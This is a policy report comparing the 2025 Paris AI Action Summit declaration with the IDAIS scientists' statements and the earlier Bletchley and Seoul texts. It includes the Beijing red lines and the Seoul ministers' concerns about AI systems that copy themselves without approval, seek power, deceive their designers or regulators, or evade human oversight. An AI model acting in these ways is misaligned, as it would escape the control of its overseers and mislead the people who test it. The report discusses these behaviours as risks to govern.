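# The 2025 Paris AI Action Summit declaration and the recommendations of scientists' dialogues on AI safety

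## What were the AI summits and the scientists' dialogues before Paris?

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government and ministers discuss artificial intelligence, with companies and researchers attending. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Each meeting produced a declaration. The full title of the Paris declaration, dated 11 February 2025, is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet.

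The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a separate series of meetings, began at about the same time. Senior scientists from China, Western countries and elsewhere meet in private and then sign a public statement on what governments and companies should do. The three statements they signed before Paris all concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risk. Frontier risk is the severe harm such models could do if people lost control of them or misused them, for instance to build weapons or attack computer networks. It was also the main subject of the Bletchley summit, but the Paris declaration contains almost nothing about it.

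### The three summits

Britain called the Bletchley meeting to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the opening day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The countries included the United States and China, as well as France and India, which later co-chaired the Paris summit. The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of the field chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

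The Seoul summit was a smaller event. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session on 21 May 2024, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders met by video, and their ministers met in Seoul the next day. The agenda had already begun to widen, with "innovation" and "inclusivity" added to safety.

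The AI Seoul Summit produced three texts, all included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, agreeing to work on risk thresholds (levels of capability or risk at which harm would be severe unless safeguards were in place). They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China signed none of the three texts. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, take this as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits, though they add that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the safety pledges companies made at Seoul.

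On 10 and 11 February 2025, France and India co-chaired the Paris meeting, which drew participants from more than 100 countries. It was called the AI Action Summit, whereas the Bletchley meeting had been called the AI Safety Summit. Its five topics were AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was not a separate topic, and the closest of the five was trust in AI.

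### How governments make a summit declaration

The government hosting a summit sets the programme and leads the drafting of the declaration. Other governments comment on drafts in the weeks beforehand. Most of this happens in private, but the EU's paperwork for Paris shows fairly clearly how one participant was involved.

On 19 November 2024 the European Commission told the Council of the EU, the body in which member states sit, that it intended to take part in the summit and endorse its statements. On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. The Commission showed drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected their comments and submitted a final version on 4 February. This chronology comes from the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Member states then voted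 in writing, and the vote closed on 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Only Italy attached a remark, saying it wanted more details of a planned platform for public-interest AI before deciding whether to join.

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) says that the version circulated on 7 February differed from the 4 February version by "a minor update in the title". The summit opened three days after the later version circulated, so for the EU, at least, negotiations had ended before any leader reached Paris. The Bletchley declaration was probably also negotiated in advance, since 28 countries could hardly have drafted it on the first morning. Anyone outside government who wanted a sentence in a declaration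 had to persuade the host, or another government involved in the drafting, well before the summit.

None of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations is legally binding, and the Commission classed the Paris text as a "non-binding instrument". The declarations' verbs are "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve". They contain no penalties and set up no body to check compliance. A government that signs one and then does nothing breaks its promise but does nothing illegal. A declaration can still put on record which problems governments agree they have, and give officials something to cite when they ask for money or staff. Bletchley had some practical results of this sort. Several states afterwards set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

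### Track II diplomacy and the people behind IDAIS

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term Track II in 1981. A Princeton University report that draws on his work defines Track II as unofficial interaction meant to help official leaders by exploring possible solutions without the demands of formal negotiation. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) points out that the participants may well know or advise ministers, but they speak for themselves.

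The usual precedent for the scientists' dialogues on AI safety is the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty people met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The conferences that followed won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) as the same kind of exchange. Gardels is not a neutral source, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted one of the IDAIS meetings.

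Guest and colleagues propose a way that private talks among scientists could affect what states do. American and Chinese actors may each hold back from safety measures because they believe the other side will not reciprocate. That belief becomes harder to hold if experts from both countries say in public that they share the same worries. The paper therefore advises organisers to keep confidential who said what, so that people talk freely, but to consider publishing an account of the result. It also lists ways a dialogue could do harm. Officials might see it as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy, and participants might damage their standing at home by meeting a rival's scientists. One of the three, Fynn Heide, was himself an organiser of IDAIS, and their paper came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement. It is best read as the design behind the dialogues,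 and it does not test whether the design works.

Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue. Bengio and Yao, who is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, leads an AI institute at Tsinghua. Russell's center, the Ditchley Foundation and FAR.AI, a non-profit safety research organisation, handled the practical work. Heide and Conor McGurk then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. The forum started as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

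The range of signatories widened as the series went on. The 19 who signed in 2023 were mostly academics. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined at the second meeting, along with the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Signatories of the third statement included a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and two people from Singapore's public bodies for AI, one of them the head of its AI safety institute. Such signatories make "unofficial" a slightly imprecise description of the dialogues. It was imprecise from the start on the Chinese side, where participants tend to have closer ties to their government than their American counterparts do, as Guest and colleagues note. The Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the second meeting, is quasi-governmental and receives state funding.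 Such ties probably help a statement reach Chinese officials, but they may also limit what Chinese participants feel able to say.

None of the signatories before the Paris summit appears to have come from a French or Indian institution. The closest was Karine Perset of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Paris.

### What the scientists asked for

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates it to 18 to 20 October 2023. Gardels places it at Bletchley Park, a different country house. The organisers held the statement back until 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The full text, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), includes the warning that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming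 decades."

Most of its recommendations are for national governments. They should require registration before anyone creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and modified versions. Registration would tell governments which powerful models exist on their territory, which they need to know to regulate them. Governments should also monitor large data centres, track incidents, and require independent audits of frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave, which later testing could check.

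The signatories also wanted red lines, which are things that, by agreement, no AI system may do or be able to do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately, and governments would cooperate to make sure that this was possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that their models were in no danger of crossing a red line. Russell told the press that developers who cannot do this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

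What the Ditchley text lacks is any list of the red lines themselves. The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, supplied one. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless humans explicitly approve the step and help with it. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
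- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

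The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system *can* do. A model able to carry out a ruinous cyberattack by itself crosses the line even if nobody ever uses it that way. The line on power covers only what a system does, which makes it easier to meet in theory but harder to test in advance. The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because testing for them is of little use if the system can deceive its testers.

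To enforce the red lines, the Beijing signatories proposed that each country register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt requirements that matched a global standard. An international audit would check each country's rules against that standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. This appears to put the pressure on states, since even a careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its country's rules were lax. Developers would still have to show through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross a line. The signatories also repeated the demand for a third of research budgets. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and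 company heads on the second day.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement and produced the longest of the three statements. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) starts by praising governments for the shared principles and AI safety institutes that the first two summits had produced, and says these efforts are "laudable and must continue". It says states should fund the institutes properly and keep convening summits. Five months before Paris, the scientists saw the summit series as a way to advance their agenda, but they also thought it fell well short, and they made three proposals.

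One proposal was for emergency preparedness agreements, in which national safety authorities would agree on model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", meaning warning signs that set off a response. An international body would bring these authorities together and, over time, might set standards and make market access depend on meeting them. Scientists were still asking for such a body in October 2026, when some 400 of them signed an open letter, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

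The next proposal, a "safety assurance framework", set out a procedure for applying the red lines. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case before deployment, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way. The signatories wanted safety cases because testing alone gives only a coarse picture of a model and can reveal dangers but not rule them out. Independent auditors would check the case, and states could require expert approval before further training. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut a model down if someone ran it outside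 the conditions the safety case had assumed.

The last proposal was for independent research on verification, meaning ways for one party to check another's safety claims without seeing its secrets. Methods include outside audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. At first, such tools would let a state check its own developers. Later, they might let it check another state, which any treaty between rivals would require.

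The Venice text is vaguer about money than its predecessors. It calls for research funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the version Gardels printed still has "a third" as an eventual target. He may have worked from an earlier draft, in which case somebody at Venice, or soon after it, thought the number was too high. Other phrases are also weaker. The international community "should consider" the three processes, and states "could" require expert approval, whereas the Ditchley signatories had written of mandatory registration and immediate termination. The group seems to have been moving towards language that governments might sign. On safety cases, though, the final text is stricter than Gardels's version, which does not mention quantitative analysis.

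### The ten demands

The three statements overlap a good deal, and their main requests reduce to ten. The order is not a ranking.

1. Registration of frontier models with governments. In all three statements, though only the Ditchley text mentions open-source copies.
2. Independent audits of frontier developers, who must also share their risk assessments with the authorities. Ditchley and Venice.
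3. Red lines for AI systems, with the shutdown of any system that crosses one. Red lines are in all three; mandatory shutdown is in the Ditchley text.
4. Proof of safety from the developer before deployment. In all three, and at Venice in the form of a safety case.
5. Risk thresholds that trigger stricter controls as a model nears a red line. Venice.
6. Incident reporting and emergency plans. Ditchley for the tracking of incidents, Venice for both.
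7. An international body or agreement with means of enforcement, including loss of market access. Beijing and Venice; the Ditchley text has only "an international coordination process".
8. A third of AI research and development spending for safety. Ditchley and Beijing, with "a significant fraction" at Venice.
9. Independent research on how to verify claims about safety. Venice.
10. Continued support for AI safety institutes, and further summits. Venice.

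## What does the Paris declaration say?

The Paris declaration has six numbered paragraphs. Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, puts its length at 799 words. A footnote restricts it to civil uses of AI, which excludes military systems. It mentions no sums of money or deadlines.

### Inclusive, sustainable and open

In paragraph 1, the signatories call the rapid development of AI "a major paradigm shift". They say they have launched "concrete actions" to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides, the gaps between people or countries with computers, internet access and digital skills and those without. They hope to do this by speeding up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and the environment. Three principles guide the actions: science, solutions and policy standards. The signatories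 elaborate only on solutions, with the phrase "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".

Paragraph 2 calls for AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and for urgent help to developing countries in building their own AI capacities.

Paragraph 3 begins by acknowledging earlier work on AI by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The previous two AI summits are not on this list and come up only later. Then follow six priorities:

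- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- creating conditions for innovation while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The declaration uses "inclusive" in two ways. The word can describe how AI's benefits are distributed, as in the passages on developing countries, gender equality and linguistic diversity, or how decisions are made, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part alongside governments. Both uses reflect a worry that a few rich countries and firms will get all the benefits and make all the decisions. The UN Secretary-General warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in a Paris speech published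 by the United Nations.

"Sustainable" also has two senses, sometimes referring to economic development, as in "sustainable growth", and sometimes to AI's use of electricity and other resources. The French government had strongly promoted the environmental sense. Its press kit for a side event, *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025), presents the summit as a turning point because it put AI's environmental impact at the centre of high-level talks. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs sums up France's position on AI as "inclusive, durable et de confiance" (inclusive, sustainable and trusted), and the first two terms are in the declaration's title.

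"Open" is the hardest of the three to define. An open model is one that anybody can download, run and modify, and paragraph 1 clearly uses the word in this sense. Elsewhere it describes an approach that anyone may join, or appears in a list of adjectives without a definition. Open models are one possible answer to market concentration, since a small company or a poor country can build on them without depending on a handful of large developers. That is probably why openness and market concentration appear together, though the declaration does not explain the connection. It also leaves each country free to regulate open models as it likes.

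The priority on market concentration is badly drafted. The English text from the Élysée, the French president's office, has the phrase "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", which could mean that concentration drives recovery. The official French translation, AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), makes clear that avoiding concentration supports recovery. Neither version includes a measure for avoiding concentration. A contributor to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* connects the priority with antitrust enforcement and doubts that the Trump administration would pursue it.

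### The initiatives launched in Paris

The rest of paragraph 3 describes projects, the largest of which is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. Its nine founding members are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It is meant to connect scattered public and private efforts and support "digital public goods", such as data and software that anyone can use. It would also help with computing power, training, auditing and finance.

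Funding for this kind of work comes from Current AI, a partnership that started at the summit but that the declaration does not name. According to ORF America's *Paris AI Action Summit*, it began with $400 million and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years to widen access to databases, software and tools. It appears to be the "AI Foundation" that Politico had described before the summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, which summarizes Politico's report, mentions plans for work on linguistic diversity, "trust and safety tooling" and a body through which media outlets could bargain collectively with AI companies.

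The signatories welcome an observatory that will study AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data. The declaration doesn't give an opening date, but the IEA's head told the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April 2025 and gather data on AI's electricity needs worldwide, according to Climate Action. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance, told Transformer that the observatory was an "important step forward" and matched recommendations from a consultation before the summit.

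France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union led a separate Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which also started in Paris. Its 91 partners included 37 technology companies, according to *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

The declaration includes a network of observatories to track how AI changes jobs, training and working conditions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the network as a voluntary platform for sharing knowledge. The French Ministry of Labour's *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance* (2025) goes further by having companies promise to consult workers' representatives before adopting AI, invest in training, protect workers' privacy and keep bias out of recruitment. A working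 group was to propose indicators by September 2025, but the companies would assess themselves.

These projects are modest, and two of the three in the declaration exist mainly to collect information. They are still more concrete than anything the declaration contains on safety.

### A UN dialogue and a map that nobody published

In paragraph 4, on global governance, the signatories want "a global reflection" on subjects including safety, innovation, human rights, consumer protection and intellectual property. Safety is listed first, but nothing suggests that the order matters.

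The firmest promise in the paragraph is to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the signatories only "reaffirmed" them. The panel would assess AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report, published on 29 January 2025, already provided such an assessment, but the declaration does not mention it.

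This paragraph came out of seven months of talks. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations tried to map AI governance and find its gaps and overlaps. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, one an Indian official and the other French, describe the result in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group agreed from the outset that governance need not mean regulation and could include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or open standards. Its talks on how to make national standards and policies compatible were "inconclusive".

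The group also reviewed existing initiatives, relying on reports from the organisations running them. The rapporteurs felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check these reports, so they shared the review only with members of the group and the officials carrying out the UN compact. The co-chairs' own statement is stronger on safety than the declaration. Singh and Verdier warn of a "race to the bottom" in which developers lose sight of "the fundamental requirements of safety".

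### What paragraph 5 does with safety

Paragraph 5 is the only one mainly about safety, and it has three sentences. The first makes the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", a phrase technology companies commonly use for the teams that handle abuse, fraud and false content on their platforms. The drafters may not have meant it in this sense, but the only risk they then name is one such teams would normally handle.

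In the middle sentence, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. In diplomatic drafting, to note a commitment is to acknowledge that it exists, which a government can do without endorsing it, promising to keep it or asking whether anyone else has kept it. The commitments include pledges that leading AI companies made at Seoul to write safety frameworks, which set out how they would handle severe risks from their models.

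Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, quotes an earlier draft of the declaration: "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments". The final declaration dropped this sentence, which would have required someone to check whether the companies had done what they promised. The article reports that the final text also dropped mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

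According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the summit's working track on trust in AI covered the network, the Report and the company commitments. The network also held its second meeting during the summit. But the governments did not include this work in the text their leaders endorsed.

The last sentence of paragraph 5 has the only promises about the future, which are to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Information integrity means, roughly, that people can rely on what they read, see and hear. AI threatens it by making convincing false images, recordings and articles easy to produce. This is a real risk, but quite different from frontier risk. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomes its inclusion but complains that no concrete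 measures follow.

The declaration does mention safety, contrary to claims in the press. The count below excludes the title, footnotes and signatories.

| Word | Times | Where |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 4 | the list of subjects for global reflection; "Trust and Safety"; the name of the Bletchley summit; praise for past cooperation |
| safe | 2 | two lists of adjectives |
| risk, risks | 1 | risks to information integrity |
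| frontier | 0 | |
| catastrophic | 0 | |
| control | 0 | |

"Safety" occurs as often as "inclusive", so such counts can prove little on their own. The words that never appear are more informative. Without "frontier", or some other term for the most capable models, the signatories could not single out the systems that the earlier summits were about. Olson is about right that "you had to squint" to find anything about safety.

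Readers who remember a Paris declaration mentioning "frontier models" are probably thinking of a later text, which a smaller group of countries and companies endorsed in November 2026. The French presidency calls it the Paris Call (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), but the Dutch government published it under the more confusing name "Paris Declaration" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

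Paragraph 6 of the 2025 text ends with a list of four events for follow-up: a summit in Kigali, Rwanda; a forum on AI ethics hosted by Thailand and UNESCO; the World AI Conference in Shanghai; and the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. None is mainly about frontier risk. India, which was to host the next summit in the series, is not among the venues.

### How little changed after 30 January

Transformer published a leaked draft dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened. Apart from footnotes and the list of signatories, it matches the final text almost word for word. The main change is that participants from "XX countries" became participants from "over 100 countries".

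The Council of the EU's copy of 7 February differs in substance in one sentence, in paragraph 4, where the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the leak and the final text, they only "take notes" of discussions in other forums. The leak, though earlier, is therefore closer to the final text. The EU may have been circulating an older wording, or the negotiators may have added the sentence on mapping and then removed it. A public reference to the mapping might have been awkward because the working group kept its review private.

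The larger changes came earlier. A December 2024 draft envisaged an international consensus on AI governance and a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the safety institutes' network, according to *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024). The final text includes no such forum. By 4 February, drafts also contained weaker language on human rights, job protection and the environment, according to *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025).

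The companies' pledge on work contains wording that seems to come from one of these longer drafts. The French Ministry of Labour quotes the declaration "adopted on 11 February" as promising to protect fundamental freedoms and to promote social justice through fair access to AI's benefits, but the adopted declaration has neither phrase. Whoever prepared the pledge probably copied from a draft and never checked it against the final version.

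The text was therefore shrinking in nearly every area, not only safety, and any explanation of why the declaration doesn't address frontier risk has to account for that. Critics who read the leaked text complained, but by then the wording was almost settled.

### Who signed

The number of signatories depends on the list. The first list from the Élysée's press service numbers 58 states but includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57. Its 73 entries also include the UN, the OECD, the research institute Inria, the university Sciences Po, consumer and digital rights groups, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. A later list, in the French translation and on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), removes the duplicate, adds Cambodia, and omits all organisations except the European Union and the African Union Commission. With 58 states, it has 60 signatories in total.

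News reports therefore give different counts. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) matches the later list. Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) gives "around 60 countries", which is close if the two unions are included. Climate Action gives 61 countries and 63 signatories. BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* reports that more countries might join later, so the higher figures may include latecomers. Some articles use 61 for all signatories, and others use it for states alone.

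All 27 EU members signed, making up nearly half of the 58 states. Seven African states signed, compared with three at Bletchley, so the word "inclusive" has some basis. China also signed, which nominally restored the link with Beijing lost at the Seoul summit, but the text placed very few demands on frontier AI developers.

Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley declaration, 22 are on the Paris list. The missing six are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British government, which had started the summits, objected to parts of the text. Most of the leading AI developers were based in the United States, whose vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn against excessive regulation.

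## How much of the scientists' agenda is in the Paris declaration?

The Paris declaration acknowledges only one of the scientists' ten demands, support for AI safety institutes and summits, and contains no promise to act on any of them. The Bletchley and Seoul texts include more of the demands, but half of the ten are missing from those as well.

### Telling a mention from a promise

When governments don't agree to a request, they usually leave it out of the summit declaration or mention it without committing to anything, rather than reject it explicitly. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which checks whether G7 countries keep their summit promises, therefore has to decide first what counts as a promise. Its *Background on Compliance Assessments* defines a commitment as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" to take some future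 action.

Hardly any sentence in the AI declarations is that specific, so the comparison below uses a looser rule with three classes:

- Absent: the text does not name what the scientists asked for, or any distinct part of it. General words such as "safe" and "governance" do not count.
- Acknowledged: the text names it, but the signatories only recognise, encourage, note or commend it, or list it among things they may do.
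- Stated intention: the signatories write that they themselves will do it, or that they plan, intend or resolve to do it. Part of the demand is enough.

This comparison counts only texts agreed by governments, which excludes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at Seoul. It also does not credit a text with the contents of other documents it refers to. The Paris declaration's signatories "note" the companies' pledges, which cover risk thresholds, but the declaration itself never mentions thresholds and so gets no credit for them.

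The UK government's website has the Bletchley Declaration, the Australian government's has all three Seoul texts on one page, and the Canadian Prime Minister's has the final Paris text. Anyone can repeat the comparison in an afternoon.

### One row in full

The second demand is for independent audits of frontier developers, who would also have to share their risk assessments with the authorities. The word "audit" is not in the Bletchley Declaration. A search for related terms, such as "external", "third party", "evaluation", "testing" and "transparency", finds a sentence in which governments "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. That covers part of the demand, the sharing of risk assessments. But the governments only encourage companies to act, so the demand is classed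 as "acknowledged".

In a later passage, the governments' own agenda "will focus on" policies that include "increased transparency by private actors". The word "will" suggests a commitment, which makes the classification less clear. But transparency in general is not an audit, and the passage doesn't specify who would receive the information or what it would contain, so the classification stays the same.

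At Seoul, ministers "recognize our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. This is much closer to an audit, since someone outside the company does the evaluating. But the ministers do not commit to requiring these evaluations, so this is "acknowledged" too.

The word "audit" occurs once in the Paris declaration, in the list of subjects on which the Public Interest AI Platform will offer help. Helping people learn to audit AI is useful, but it does not oblige frontier developers to let auditors in. The signatories also promise to "continue the work on AI transparency", but do not say who should be transparent or to whom. By the rule, the demand is absent, though a lenient reader could call it acknowledged.

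### The ten demands compared

| Demand | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration of frontier models | absent | absent | absent |
| 2. Independent audits and shared risk assessments | acknowledged: "encourage" transparency | acknowledged: "recognize our increasing role" | absent |
| 3. Red lines, with shutdown | absent | absent | absent |
| 4. Proof of safety before deployment | acknowledged: developers' "particularly strong responsibility" | acknowledged: "particular responsibility of developers" | absent |
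| 5. Risk thresholds | absent | stated intention: "plan to collaborate" | absent |
| 6. Incident reporting and emergency plans | absent | acknowledged: steps that "may include" monitoring incidents | absent |
| 7. International body or agreement with enforcement | absent | absent | absent |
| 8. A third of research spending for safety | absent | absent | absent |
| 9. Research on verifying safety claims | absent | absent | absent |
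| 10. Support for safety institutes and further summits | stated intention: "resolve" to cooperate, including at future summits | stated intention: "plan to share best practices" through the institutes | acknowledged: "commend the role" of past summits |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The entries for proof of safety are generous, because governments at Bletchley and Seoul put responsibility on developers without asking them to prove anything before release. The entries for verification are strict, because they don't count support for general safety research. Governments at Bletchley resolved to support a research network on frontier AI safety, and leaders at Seoul announced a similar ambition. A reader who considers such research part of the demand would change the Bletchley and Seoul entries to "stated intention" and leave the Paris entry as it is.

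The result in the enforcement row depends on which IDAIS statement is used for comparison. In all three summit texts, the signatories say they intend to cooperate in some way, which might satisfy the mild wording from Ditchley. The relevant promise in Paris was to start the UN's Global Dialogue, which covers AI governance in general. No summit text includes the means of enforcement that the Beijing and Venice statements call for.

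The Seoul column also has an advantage over the others because it combines three texts. Only the ministers' statement contains the plan for thresholds and the passage on external evaluations; leaders signed the other two texts. Comparing only the leaders' texts would make the drop from Seoul to Paris look smaller.

### What was never there to drop

No summit text includes registration, red lines with mandatory shutdown, or the one-third share for safety. A search for "register", "red line", "shut down", "terminate", and "one third" finds nothing, and the closest passages are only loosely related.

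The closest match to registration is in the Seoul leaders' statement on safety science, which lists "the sharing of information about models" among possible steps. A register is different because it obliges a developer to tell the government that a model exists. On shutdown, the Seoul ministers mention the "capacity for meaningful human oversight" as a safeguard, but people can oversee a system without having the power to turn it off, let alone a duty to turn off every copy. On funding, the ministers describe governments' role in prioritizing investment and research, but the purpose is AI innovation.

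Some of the gaps may reflect timing rather than refusal. The Ditchley statement came out the day before the Bletchley summit, probably too late to change a text that 28 countries had to agree on. The statement contains six of the ten demands, and the Bletchley Declaration acknowledges two of those six. The demand for international enforcement first appeared in the Beijing statement, two months before the Seoul summit. The demand for verification research first appeared in the Venice statement in September 2024, so Paris was the first summit that could have taken it up.

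Britain and South Korea had left out the most intrusive parts of the agenda well before France took over. These parts would all have required national laws, large sums of money or power over private companies. The governments at the first two summits accepted mostly a description of the problem and promises to study it together.

### The missing description of frontier risk

That description is the first thing the Paris declaration dropped. The scientists had no need to ask for it, so it is not among their ten demands, but they assumed it in all ten.

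In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. They traced these risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where systems pursue something other than what people want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were also concerned that developers do not fully understand their models, which makes the models' capabilities hard to predict.

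Ministers at Seoul had already dropped the word "catastrophic" and wrote of "severe" risks instead, but they were more precise about what they feared. They wrote that a model might help non-state groups make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. These risks are close to three of the five Beijing red lines, but the ministers did not forbid any of the behaviour they described.

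The Paris declaration has no equivalent passage. The only risk it names, to information integrity, is also in the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions deceptive content as a separate problem and disinformation as something that frontier systems "may amplify". Paris dropped the other risks on Bletchley's list. A table of demands may understate this loss, because an official who wanted money to test models for biological risks could cite a sentence from Bletchley or Seoul, but not from Paris.

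### The plan for risk thresholds

The Paris declaration also dropped a more specific plan from paragraph W3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Ministers had planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals to discuss before the French summit.

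These thresholds would have been weaker than red lines. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, while noting that no definition is universally accepted. Under the ministers' wording, a developer could release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. The ministers also hedged the plan, stating an "ambition" to develop "proposals" for "consideration".

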